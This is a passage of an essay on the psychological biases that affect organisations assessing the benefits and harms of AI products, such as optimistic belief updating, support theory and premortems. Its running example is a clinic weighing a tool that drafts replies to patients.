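Both sides therefore accept that the task can create a bias, but they disagree about whether it did so in the original experiment. Differences in how far people could move their estimates cannot alone explain the 2011 result. Dividing each update in the table by its gap gives one-half for all five people, whereas Sharot and colleagues found different ratios for good and bad news. These ratios do not address the robbery problem, for which Garrett and Sharot cite two studies in which participants also estimated the average person's risk, so that the researchers could classify the news correctly. The bias remained, because the original method had misclassified few of the answers.

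When 32 people were compared with a perfect Bayesian reasoner, they departed further from it after bad news. Shah and colleagues had simulated 52 unbiased reasoners who looked optimistic, but 93% of them believed they were safer than average. Real participants gave themselves odds that were on average 1.12 times those they gave someone like them, which is close to equal, and an independent group found a ratio of 1.55. Ratios above 1 should make unbiased people look pessimistic.

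Garrett and Sharot ran a new experiment with everyday events. To get real base rates, they asked 227 people which events had happened to them in the past month, then chose 54 events with rates centred on 50%. Another 142 people did the updating task. For bad events, such as an argument with a relative, estimates moved 10.7 points after good news and 6.6 after bad news. For good events, they moved 8.7 and 7.8 points. The reversal disappeared, but the bias for good events was less than one percentage point. As in earlier studies, the researchers had excluded volunteers whose answers suggested possible depression, 56 in this case. Since depressed people may be less prone to the bias, it could be smaller in the population as a whole.

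The dispute has continued. In *Optimism where there is none* (2022), Burton, Harris and colleagues used events that were neither good nor bad. They still found lopsided updating, which would point to a fault in the method, since nobody has a reason to be optimistic about a neutral event. In *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* (2023), Garrett and Sharot argued that those data did not support the conclusion, and they found no such bias in a new sample. Theirs is the only replication of the neutral-event experiment listed in the FORRT replication atlas, an online record of repeated studies, and it was done by researchers on one side of the dispute.

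Some of the disagreement may be about how much people learn from any news. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* concludes that much of the evidence for optimism is open to doubt, and that people commonly revise their beliefs less than they should. The bias may also depend on circumstances. In *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating*, 58 people who did the task outside the pandemic showed the bias, but it was weaker among 65 people who did it during the pandemic. Because the two groups were made up of different people, something other than the pandemic might explain part of the difference.

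People seem more likely than not to underreact to bad news about their own risks, though the size of the effect is uncertain. If an assessor behaved like the participants in the 2011 study, the consequences for the clinic would be modest but real. Suppose a pilot finds 7% of drafted replies unsafe. With the ratios of 0.72 and 0.33, an assessor who had expected 11% would lower the estimate to about 8%, while one who had expected 3% would raise it only to about 4%. The comparison is strained, because the 7% is a risk to patients and the assessor may not want to believe it is low. But Sharot and colleagues do cite evidence that professionals can be too optimistic about other people's affairs, including financial analysts who expect improbably high profits and family lawyers who underestimate the damage divorce does.

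### Pros and cons of distant actions

An organisation assessing a system a year before release might think of different arguments than it would a week before. Eyal, Liberman and colleagues (2004), in *The pros and cons of temporally near and distant action*, asked people for arguments for and against various actions. Participants gave more pros and fewer cons when they expected the action to happen further in the future. The pattern held for new exam procedures, public policies and personal behaviour. Because public policies affect other people, this experiment is closer to an AI assessment than most research on optimism.

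The researchers explain this by proposing that whether people consider cons depends on the pros. Someone offered a job might ask about the commute only if the work sounds interesting, but she would want to know whether the work is interesting even if the commute were awful. In other experiments, Eyal and colleagues found that people considered cons only when there were enough pros, but considered pros regardless of the cons. They combined this with construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events in terms of a few essential features and about near events in concrete detail. If pros are more essential than cons, pros should dominate people's thinking about distant actions.

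Recent evidence has badly weakened the theory that people think more abstractly about distant events. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, tested it on 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. The part of the project about time, with 2,941 participants, repeated a well-known 1998 experiment in which people thought about everyday actions that would happen either tomorrow or next year. For locking a door, they chose between "putting a key in the lock", which describes the means, and "securing the house", which describes the purpose. The original researchers found that distance made people much more likely to choose the purpose, an effect of 0.92 standard deviations, but Calderon and colleagues found an effect of 0.08. They also cite Maier and colleagues, who reanalysed the earlier literature and estimated that the average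 effect of distance on abstract thinking was near zero after correcting for bias.

Calderon and colleagues did not ask anyone to list pros and cons, so the 2004 finding could still hold for some other reason. For example, a student facing a new exam next week has to think about revising for it, while a student facing it next year can think about whether it is fairer. But the finding was based on a theory that is now in serious doubt, so it needs its own large replication before anyone uses it to schedule assessments.

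Distance in time can make bad events look worse. *Temporal Construal* (Trope and Liberman, 2003) describes an experiment in which people listed the events they expected on a good day or a bad day, either tomorrow or a year away. The distant good day seemed better than the near one, and the distant bad day seemed worse. The paper also reports that people discount future losses of money less steeply than future gains. This counts against Rozin and Royzman's tentative suggestion that bad events lose their force faster than good ones as they become more distant.

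### Liking a technology and judging its risks

An assessor has to judge a system's benefits and its risks, and one judgement can affect the other. In a study published in 2000, the psychologist Melissa Finucane and colleagues proposed that people consult their general feeling about a technology when they judge its benefits or its risks. Someone who likes nuclear power tends to rate its benefits as high and its risks as low, and someone who dislikes it tends to do the opposite. The researchers called this the affect heuristic, after the psychologists' word for such feelings.

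In one study, participants read about technologies that included nuclear power and food preservatives. Some read that the benefits were high, some read that the benefits were low, and others read only about the risks. People who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimates of the risks, even though they had learned nothing new about them. People's judgements of risk and benefit were also more strongly opposed when they had to answer quickly.

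Part of this could be reasonable inference. A reader might guess that a very useful technology has attracted a lot of investment in safety, or that regulators would have withdrawn it if it were dangerous. But if the facts don't support such a guess, the assessor counts the benefits twice, once as benefits and again as a reason to worry less.

Research on the affect heuristic is more relevant to AI products than research on personal misfortunes, because its participants judged technologies that affect the whole of society. But the heuristic doesn't always favour benefits. In the same experiment, telling people that the risks were high made them think less of the benefits. The clinic's manager, who begins with the sales brochure, may decide that a missed infection is unlikely, while a colleague who begins with a report of a missed infection may doubt that the tool saves any effort. Both would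 be making the same mistake, and an organisation's assessment might depend on what it handed out before the meeting.

### Predicting one's own work and other people's

In the planning fallacy, people confidently expect their own project to go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports five experiments on it. In the last three, the researchers recorded people's thoughts as well as their predictions.

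Researchers asked 37 students who were finishing their honours theses when they would submit them. The 33 who submitted before the records ended had predicted 33.9 days on average, but they took 55.5. The students had also estimated how long it would take if everything went as badly as possible. Their average answer was 48.6 days, about a week less than they actually took, which suggests that worst-case scenarios written by the people doing the work may also be too optimistic. In another experiment, students said they were 74% certain of finishing their academic projects by the dates they gave, but only 37% of the projects were finished in time. Telling them that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference, so they were probably not just trying to make a good impression.

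The researchers asked 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. In the usable recordings, 71% of the thoughts were about plans for doing the work, 3% were about problems that might arise, and 1% were about past problems. A typical student worked out which afternoons were free and never considered falling ill. The researchers hadn't asked the students to look for problems, so the experiment shows what came to mind spontaneously, but not what the students could have found by trying. The content of their thoughts was also unrelated to whether they finished on time.

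In a fourth experiment, some students described how close to the deadline they usually finished, and then predicted when they would complete a one-hour computer exercise. They were still too optimistic, despite this reminder of the past. The bias disappeared only when the researchers had students write a plausible story in which the new exercise went the way their work usually did. These students predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0. But their individual predictions were still typically off by 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 for students who had received no such help, because some of them had become too pessimistic. A premortem, in which a team assumes that its plan has failed and lists the reasons, might likewise remove a bias without making individual forecasts more accurate.

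*Backward planning* cites later studies that found the same tendency in many kinds of personal, academic and work-related tasks. Groups may be more prone to it than individuals. *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported on research by Buehler, Messervey and Griffin in which people made more optimistic estimates after discussing a task together. The participants' notes suggested that they had focused on factors such as their team-mates' apparent ability. The researchers advised forecasters to collect individual estimates and combine them.

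In their fifth experiment, Buehler and colleagues compared people doing a task with outside observers. They told 123 observers about students who were about to do the computer exercise, including when each student expected to finish, and asked the observers for their own predictions.

| | Students doing the exercise | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 5.5 days | 8.5 days |
| Actual average | 6.8 days | 6.8 days |
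| Average size of error | 1.8 days | 2.7 days |
| Share who mentioned possible problems | 10% | 43% |

The observers were about four times as likely as the students to think of something that could go wrong. On average, they overestimated the delay by slightly more than the students underestimated it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The employees who build an AI system are in much the same position as the students, since they are busy working out how to make it succeed. An outside assessor is more like an observer. If the comparison holds, builders will mention few problems unless asked, and outsiders will mention more but may exaggerate the danger. The comparison is safest for predictions about the project itself, such as when the clinic will have the tool working and how much staff time it will take to check drafts. It is less safe for predicting harm to patients,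 because an observer with no medical knowledge could find many faults in the schedule without thinking of an infection.

Of the observers who saw only the student's thoughts and plans, 59% mentioned a possible problem, compared with 34% of those who saw only the student's past record. Yet those who read the plans were no more pessimistic. They expected the student to finish slightly sooner, in 8.0 days instead of 8.8.

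## Experiments on incomplete lists of what could go wrong

An assessor who works from a list of possible problems and doesn't notice what is missing from it will underestimate the danger, even if she has no wish for the tool to succeed. Some of the best evidence comes from a task in which every possible answer was a fault, so participants had no good outcome to hope for.

### A car that will not start

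A fault tree is a diagram that begins with a failure and branches into its possible causes. Engineers use fault trees to estimate how often complex systems will break down. In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein drew one for a car that will not start. Its seven main branches were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, mischief or vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

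Other participants did the same task with a shorter tree, from which the researchers had removed the branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief. College students who saw the full tree put 19.5, 14.4 and 5.1 cases under those branches, respectively, and 7.8 under "all other problems". If students who saw the shorter tree had noticed the gap, they should have put all 46.8 of these cases under "all other problems", but they put only 14.0 there.

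| Participants | Branches removed | Cases that belonged under "all other problems" | Cases they put there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8 | 14.0 |
| Students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 61.1 | 22.7 |
| Experienced mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1 | 21.5 |

The mechanics did better than the students, but they still assigned "all other problems" only about half of the cases that belonged there. Both groups spread the missing cases over the branches they could see. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were also less biased than people who knew less, but they still didn't adjust completely.

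Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people do this. The missing causes may not come to mind. People may also be unsure where a cause belongs, and put a faulty ignition switch under the battery because both are electrical. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important, which would often be sensible. To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the tree's supposed origin was, and had people come up with causes as a separate task. They concluded that the failure to think of causes was a broad threat to fault trees and that ambiguous categories made it worse.

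An assessment template is also a list of things that could go wrong. Suppose the clinic's template for the drafting tool has boxes for privacy, security, unfair treatment and "other risks". A reply that omits urgent advice would go under "other risks", along with wrong doses and mixed-up records. If the assessor behaves like the mechanics, she will give that box about half the weight she should.

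### Why naming a possibility makes it seem likelier

In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler offered a general account of such mistakes. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can seem unequally likely. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. As Brenner and Koehler (1999) explain in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, if exactly one of two descriptions *A* and *B* must be true, the judged probability of *A* is its share of the total support:

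P(*A*, *B*) = s(*A*) / (s(*A*) + s(*B*))

If *A* has three units of support and *B* has one, people judge *A* to be 75% likely. So far this resembles ordinary probability. The difference appears when someone splits a category into named parts. Let *A* be "he will fly to Miami this year", *A*₁ "he will fly there for business" and *A*₂ "he will fly there for pleasure". The theory assumes that

s(*A*) ≤ s(*A*₁ or *A*₂) ≤ s(*A*₁) + s(*A*₂)

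Support for the trip usually increases when the description mentions both reasons, and increases further when people judge each reason separately. Mentioning a reason may remind people of something they had overlooked, or make one they already had in mind seem more important.

"Everything else" has the opposite problem: it packs many possibilities into one vague description. Brenner and Koehler express its support as a fraction of the support its parts would receive separately. They describe earlier work suggesting that this fraction shrinks as the evidence for the named possibility gets stronger. In one study, people judged how likely each of five murder suspects was to be guilty. Their answers added up to more than 100%, and the excess grew when the researchers supplied more incriminating evidence about every suspect. If the same applies to AI, extensive test results about one known risk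 might lead assessors to give less attention to risks nobody has named.

Doctors make these mistakes in their own field. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half saw the same list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. The first group gave "none of the above" 50% on average, while the second gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined 69%. The estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% in the first group and 16% in the second.

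Reminding doctors of forgotten diagnoses could explain that result, but not the next one. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 52 expert physicians a description of a man admitted to hospital after a heart attack, and each physician judged the chance of one outcome.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
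| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

The estimates add up to 164%, although exactly one of these outcomes must happen. No physician could have forgotten that a patient might live for five years, so the range apparently seemed likelier because somebody had singled it out. When medical students judged the chance of either survival or death in hospital, the only two possibilities, the averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. So people weren't just overestimating whatever the researchers asked about.

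A last experiment tested whether a longer list changes decisions. Medical students read about a woman with fever and headache who was taking steroids for lupus. The share who recommended a brain scan was 20% when the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, and 32% when it also mentioned four others, including an infection inside the skull. The students may have taken the longer list as a hint from an expert, which is harder to rule out here than in the heart attack experiment. But staff can also take a prompt on an assessment form as a hint, and an organisation that wants them to consider a danger may not mind why they do.

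### "Other harms" at the clinic

Suppose the clinic's manager has to estimate the chance that the drafting tool will seriously harm a patient in its first year. She classifies the year by the first serious harm, if any, so that the possibilities don't overlap. Her form lists a missed emergency and "other harms". She sees two units of support for a missed emergency, one for other harms and nine for a year without serious harm, so her estimate is 3 in 12, or 25%.

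Another version of the form replaces "other harms" with five named ones: a wrong dose, advice based on another patient's record, false reassurance about a test result, a private detail sent to a relative who shares the account, and a mistranslated instruction. If each receives 0.6 units of support, the five have three units instead of one. The estimate becomes 5 in 14, or about 36%, although nobody has learned anything about the tool. These numbers are invented, but any assessor who discounts "other harms" will change her estimate in the same direction.

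In this example, 36% is not necessarily more accurate than 25%. The physicians in the heart attack experiment overestimated every outcome compared with published frequencies, so splitting a category can push its total too high. Support theory also treats harms and benefits the same way. If the form had named five harms and grouped the advantages as "other benefits", it would have made the tool look worse than the evidence warranted. The theory predicts an imbalance in favour of benefits only when they are listed in more detail than harms. That may be common, since a system's designers have usually named its intended benefits already.

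Naming examples can also make a category seem less likely. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski found that people judged death from a "natural cause" to be more likely than death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause". They suggest that people interpret a category through its typical members. If so, people think of heart disease when they read "natural cause", and mentioning asthma draws their attention to a less common cause of death. A form that illustrated "other harms" only with exotic examples might therefore make those harms seem less likely than a form with no examples would. Asking for a separate estimate of each harm would reduce this problem, but the total could then be too high.

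Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities described in similar detail. Following this advice, the clinic would list about as many specific benefits as harms when judging the tool's overall value, or use broad categories for both.

### When a long list of failures raises confidence

Asking people to list more harms could make harms seem rarer, because people may draw conclusions from how hard the list is to fill. In a 1991 experiment by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, people who recalled six occasions on which they had been assertive rated themselves as more assertive than people who recalled twelve. Those asked for twelve had struggled to find them, and they seem to have concluded that they couldn't be very assertive if examples were so scarce.

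Sanna and Schwarz, in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, applied the idea to predictions. They asked 227 psychology students about a real exam, either 28 days before it, a few minutes before it, or just after the students learned their grades. They first asked some students to list three or twelve things that might lead them to do well, and others to list three or twelve that might lead them to do badly. The rest listed nothing. Students asked for twelve managed about ten on average and found it much harder than those asked for three.

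Among students who made no list, those asked a month before the exam rated their chance of success at 8.2 on an 11-point scale, and those asked just before it rated theirs at 7.0. Minutes before the exam, students who had listed twelve reasons for failure averaged 8.0, so they were about as confident as students who had listed three reasons for success, who averaged 8.2. A month before the exam, students who had listed twelve reasons for success averaged 7.0 and were no more confident than students who had listed three reasons for failure, who averaged 6.9.

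The length of the list also affected students' plans. Sanna and Schwarz combined predictions of when students would finish studying and how long they would spend on it into one measure in days. A month before the exam, students who made no list averaged 4.4 days, compared with 0.3 reported by students about to sit the exam. Listing three reasons for failure reduced the average prediction to 1.1, which removed most of the error, but listing twelve left it at 4.5, no better than making no list.

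These results need confirmation from larger samples, because the 227 students were split into 20 groups of about 11. The researchers also compared the 8.0 with the confidence of students a month before the exam. They did not report a direct test against the 7.0 of students who were asked minutes before the exam and had made no list. Their explanation fits the whole pattern well, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

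If the effect is real, a form with twelve blank rows for harms could reassure the person who fills it in. At the clinic, the manager might think of three dangers quickly, spend an hour looking for six more, and decide that a tool with so few obvious faults must be fairly safe. That would be reasonable if she knew how to search for harms, but if she had never seen how a drafted reply can fail, her difficulty would mostly reflect her own lack of knowledge. A colleague who read the finished list would see nine harms without feeling the effort of finding them, so it might be better for one person to make the list and another to judge the risk. It might also help to collect three harms from each of four people instead of twelve from one.

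### Imagining the typical case

People who try to imagine a system in use tend to imagine an ordinary day. Kane, Van Boven and McGraw (2012) found in *Prototypical prospection* that imagined futures are more typical than remembered pasts, and more like one another. In one experiment, 73 people described either three times they had ordered pizza or three times they would order it. Those who described future orders rated them as more similar to each other than those who described past orders did (6.58 versus 5.43 on a nine-point scale). They also rated them as closer to a typical order, but that difference was not statistically significant. In an experiment about meeting homeless people, both differences were significant.

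In both experiments people rated their own descriptions, so Kane and colleagues also had 38 students draw a tropical holiday they had taken a year earlier or would take in a year's time. They paired each drawing of a future holiday with one of a past holiday and asked 21 other people, who did not know about the past-future difference, which drawing was closer to the prototype of a holiday. The judges chose the future holiday 59% of the time. The published test seems to compare this figure with zero instead of 50%, but correcting the error still leaves a clear, though modest, difference.

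A typical message to the drafting tool might be a question about a blood test, which a typical draft would answer well enough. A message about shivering during chemotherapy is unusual. An assessor who imagined ten messages might imagine ten questions about blood tests and miss the dangerous message for reasons unrelated to hope. Kane and colleagues also report that students found it easier to imagine their next visit to the dentist than to recall their last one. An assessor may therefore find it easy to imagine messages and wrongly conclude that she has covered the possibilities.

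Imagining typical cases can also miss benefits, such as when a rare patient asks for help only because a reply was unusually kind. And when the typical use of a system is harmful, imagining it will reveal the harm. Imagining typical cases favours benefits over harms mainly when a system works well on ordinary days and fails on unusual ones. Many products that reach an assessment are probably like this. The clinic could avoid some of the problem by drawing 100 old messages at random and asking what the tool would do with each, since real messages vary in ways that an assessor would not think to invent.

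### The order of the questions

According to query theory, the order in which people ask themselves questions affects the answers they find. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan (2007) proposed the theory in *Aspects of Endowment* to explain why people who have just received a coffee mug typically demand at least twice as much money to give it up as other people would need to choose cash over the mug. The usual explanation is that people feel the loss of a mug more strongly than the gain of one.

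Johnson and colleagues suggested an explanation based on memory. An owner first asks herself why she should keep the mug, then why she might prefer the money. Someone without a mug asks the same questions in the opposite order. Answering the first question makes it harder to recall answers to the second, which psychologists call output interference. Each person therefore finds more reasons for the option she considers first.

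The researchers asked participants to list their reasons. Owners and non-owners gave different ones, and these reasons predicted how much they thought the mug was worth. The price difference disappeared when the researchers made people consider the questions in the order that did not come naturally to them. Changing the order could also produce a similar difference among people who did not own the mug.

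The theory predicts that people will find more benefits and fewer harms, and judge the overall value more favourably, when an assessment form asks about benefits first than when it asks about harms first. The affect heuristic suggests the same. But asking about harms first should suppress benefits by the same process, so it would not make the form neutral. If interference between memories is the cause, it might help to have different people answer the two questions, or to have one person answer them on different days.

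No experiment appears to have tested this prediction on AI assessment forms. Valuing a mug takes a few minutes and relies on what comes to mind, whereas an assessor may spend weeks on a form, consult documents and return to earlier answers. She may also have thought about the benefits long before opening the form, so the order of its questions might matter less than the order in which she first considered benefits and harms. A direct test would randomly assign assessors to a form that asks about benefits first or harms first, giving equal space and time to each. Researchers could then compare the answers with a separately compiled list of foreseeable benefits and harms.

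## Premortems and prospective hindsight

An organisation whose lists of harms are too short can run a premortem, in which people imagine that something has already gone wrong and explain what happened. Assessment forms usually require them to list what might go wrong. The premortem relies on prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. Psychologists, managers and contractors at American nuclear sites have all recommended premortems, but Collins, in *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, describes the academic literature as thin.

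### Klein's procedure

The standard version comes from *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), a short article for managers by the psychologist Gary Klein. It has five steps:

1. Someone briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone writes down alone every reason they can think of for the failure, including reasons they would normally be too tactful to mention.
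4. Each person in turn, starting with the project manager, reads out one reason that nobody else has given, and they keep going round until the group has recorded them all.
5. The project manager reviews the list afterwards and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Klein argues that many projects fail because people keep their doubts to themselves during planning. In a premortem, the leader tells everyone to assume the project has failed, so a doubter can help explain the failure without having to predict it or contradict the boss.

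One of Klein's examples is a project to give military planners new software for air campaigns. A man who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the premortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops some users had in the field. The developers had already written a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In another organisation, a premortem revealed that the team would not have time to prepare a business case before a corporate review, which nobody had brought up in a 90-minute meeting. In the first case, the man probably already knew about the problem and the developers about the shortcut, so the exercise got them to disclose what they knew. The second team may not have thought of its problem until the premortem. These anecdotes don't show whether premortems more often get people to disclose problems they already know about or to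 think of new ones.

Contractors at Savannah River, a nuclear site in South Carolina, adopted the method soon after Klein's article appeared. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 report by EFCOG, an association of such contractors, adds practical details. The facilitator describes a failure so bad that team members would avoid one another's eyes in the street. They then write in silence for up to 20 minutes. The team includes a "wild card", an experienced person with no direct connection to the project. After agreeing on a response to each risk, members can use sticky notes to vote for the three risks that worry them most.

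### A premortem on the drafting tool

Suppose the clinic's manager tries this before buying the tool that drafts replies to patients. She invites a doctor, a nurse, a receptionist and, for an outside view, a pharmacist from across the road. She asks them to imagine that a year has passed, the clinic switched the tool off last week, and nobody wants to talk about it. They write for ten minutes about what went wrong, then take turns reading out their reasons.

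| Person | What went wrong | Change to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | The vendor doubled the price after the trial, and we never saved any time | Agree on a two-year price; time some replies before and after the launch |
| Doctor | By March I had stopped reading drafts to the end, and I sent one that should have told a patient to go to hospital | A nurse phones every chemotherapy patient who reports a symptom |
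| Nurse | Evening messages already had a draft attached, so each of us thought a colleague was dealing with them | Give every message a named owner |
| Receptionist | Patients guessed that software was writing to them and started phoning instead | Explain the tool to patients before the launch |
| Pharmacist | The vendor changed the model in August, and the new drafts confused two drugs with similar names | Check 100 drafts after every update |

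The doctor, the nurse and the pharmacist described harms. The manager and the receptionist described a disappointing purchase, which is also a valid answer, because a project can fail without hurting anyone. Klein's own examples are all of this second kind, including a billion-dollar sustainability project imagined to have failed because interest waned when the chief executive retired.

A project that succeeds while harming people is more worrying for an assessment of harms than one that fails without harming anyone. The drafting tool could please the staff for years while occasionally delaying someone's treatment, and asking the team to imagine that the project had failed would not direct their attention to those delays. The manager might do better to ask them to imagine that the tool is a great success and popular with everyone, but that the clinic has just learned it badly hurt a patient.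 She could then repeat the exercise, imagining harm to someone who never uses the tool. No experiment discussed here compares these instructions, but the choice between them determines what the team tries to explain.

### The 30% claim

Klein supports the method with a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, writing that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". In the study, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington counted the reasons without assessing their quality, so, as Collins points out, the study did not show that people identified reasons more correctly. EFCOG, citing Klein's article, departs further from the study by crediting the method with an improvement of up to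 30% in the ability to identify risks.

The correction matters because a longer list isn't necessarily better. If the clinic's staff would normally think of ten reasons for failure, a 30% gain gives them thirteen. The extra three might be real dangers, but they might also be far-fetched or repeat earlier reasons in different words. To find out, the staff would need evidence from outside the exercise, such as a record of what later went wrong at other clinics.

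The instruction to look back on a failure makes the failure certain and puts it in the past. The certainty seems to matter more than the timing. In the 1989 experiments, people explained an event that was certain differently from one that only might happen, but it made little difference whether the event lay in the past or the future. If that is right, "this tool will definitely fail, so why does it?" should work about as well as "this tool has failed". Certainty probably helps because a team that has agreed to assume failure doesn't have to argue about whether failure is likely, and can spend the time on causes.

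### Trials against other methods

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem on 178 university students, who evaluated a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. As Collins describes it, the experiment had five conditions, including one in which students listed pros and cons and one in which they listed only cons. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either of these. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

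The premortem group and the group listing cons both looked only for faults, so attention to faults cannot explain the whole difference between them. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins attribute part of it to the certainty of the failure. But confidence should fall only if it was too high to begin with, and the experiment did not establish how well the plan would have worked. The rebound in confidence is also hard to interpret. It was justified if the students' solutions would have fixed the plan, but a manager at the clinic might feel reassured by five proposed safeguards that nobody ever puts in place.

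Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) came closer to measuring whether premortems find the right problems. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team had 45 minutes to find the risks in the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. The plan came from a real case, so the researchers knew which unexpected problems had followed.

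A panel of senior academics scored every risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method each team had used. A risk counted as good if it scored above 70 on both. Premortem teams found significantly more good risks and proposed more effective changes to the plan. They were also better at naming the surprises that people in the original case had missed.

This is the best evidence that premortems work, because the surprises provide a standard from outside the exercise. But 101 people make only about 20 teams, and one torpedo project may not resemble other projects. The methods also differed in more than the assumption of failure. In a premortem, people write alone before anyone speaks, while people who brainstorm usually talk from the start. *Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, cites a meta-analysis which found that people think of fewer unique ideas when they brainstorm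 in groups than when they brainstorm alone. Some of the premortem teams' advantage may therefore have come from writing alone first. A trial in which both groups did this would show how much the assumed failure adds.

Few researchers have measured what happens when a team carries out its plan. *Premortem light* (2016) reports an exception. At Michigan Technological University, 48 trainee officers tackled six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. Each team used a shortened premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the other half. With the premortem, teams made fewer errors and were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and the course took no longer overall. Because each team was compared with itself, differences between teams cannot explain the result. However, the challenges gave quick, visible feedback, which the clinic would not get from a patient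 who waited until morning.

Two further experiments at the same university compared the premortem with asking people to imagine the worst case. In one, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the number of reasons or solutions they gave did not differ significantly between the methods. In the other, 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, and those who did a premortem gave more reasons. In both experiments, people gave different kinds of reasons depending on the method. Assuming failure may therefore help more when people don't know the plan well, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. Neither shows that the additional or different reasons were better. The clinic might reasonably use both prompts, since they seem to turn up different problems.

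The largest field record of premortems comes from Savannah River, where participants identified 1,232 risks in 39 sessions of about three hours each, an average of 32 per session. In the projects that later compiled a full risk register, 313 of the 425 entries (74%) came from the premortem. EFCOG concludes that the technique finds risks far more efficiently than others. However, the premortem always came first, before anyone had listed the obvious risks, so any method used at that stage would have looked productive.

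Teams found the other 112 risks later, by going through their projects activity by activity, partly using checklists. The proportion of serious risks was similar to that among the premortem risks, so the premortems had missed serious risks as well as minor ones. The teams knew more about their projects by then, which may partly explain why they found risks they had missed before. Still, an organisation that stopped after a premortem would probably have missed about a quarter of the risks its own staff could find.

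### Assuming success

Prospective hindsight can be used to imagine benefits as well as harms. A team told that its plan had succeeded brilliantly would look for reasons why, and by the logic of the 1989 study, it should find more reasons than a team told that the plan might succeed. The premortem turns up harms because Klein chose failure as the event to explain.

People also tend to judge a hypothetical outcome more likely after explaining why it might happen, an effect psychologists call the explanation bias. A doctor who has spent ten minutes explaining why the drafting tool failed may come away thinking that failure is more likely, even if she has learned nothing new about the tool.

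Keysor and colleagues compared the effects of imagining failure and imagining success. They asked 53 students to imagine an email that announced a possible security breach at their university and gave everyone five days to change their password or lose access to the network. The students rated their confidence that this plan would succeed. One group then assumed that the plan had completely failed and explained why, a second did the same for complete success, and a third did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the failure group than in the other two, which did not differ from each other. In a second experiment with 43 students, a premortem changed confidence by a similar amount whether students did it alone or in groups.

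One explanation for the uneven result is that people evaluating a plan already have the reasons for success in mind, so being asked for them adds little. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues describe earlier research consistent with this, in which people's confidence changed more when they came up with reasons against a view they favoured than when they came up with reasons for it. The benefit of asking for both is less clear. In one experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, people who listed reasons on both sides were less overconfident, but the effect did not appear in the next experiment.

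If this explanation is correct, the most useful assumption depends on what the assessor already believes. A developer's staff need to assume failure. A drug reviewer who worries mainly about approving something dangerous might learn more by assuming that a rejected drug would have saved lives and explaining how. None of these trials tested such reviewers, so this is a prediction.

An assessor who wants to weigh benefits against harms should also give the two exercises equal time. Suppose the clinic's staff could list ten benefits and ten harms without a premortem. If a premortem produced 30% more harms, they would have ten benefits and thirteen harms, and the difference would come from the exercise rather than the tool.

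### Blaming bad luck

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports the main evidence against the technique. The poster covers three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in all. People predicted basketball playoffs (937 participants) or fantasy football results (708), set a health goal (615), or said how many anagrams they would solve (85). Everyone except those with health goals could earn money for doing well.

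Some participants then imagined that the result had been bad and gave at least two reasons for it. Others imagined a good result, which the researchers call a "preparade", imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing. Participants could then try to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing their prediction.

Premortems reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who imagined failure also blamed it more on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less on their own skill and effort. They were no more likely than the others to take action.

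The blame may be partly fair for basketball, since nobody predicting a game can control the players, but it is harder to defend for health goals and anagrams. At the clinic, people who reasoned this way would say that the vendor changed the model or that patients wrote confusing messages, and would not admit that they had stopped reading the drafts. The leader could ask everyone for at least one cause that somebody in the room could have prevented.

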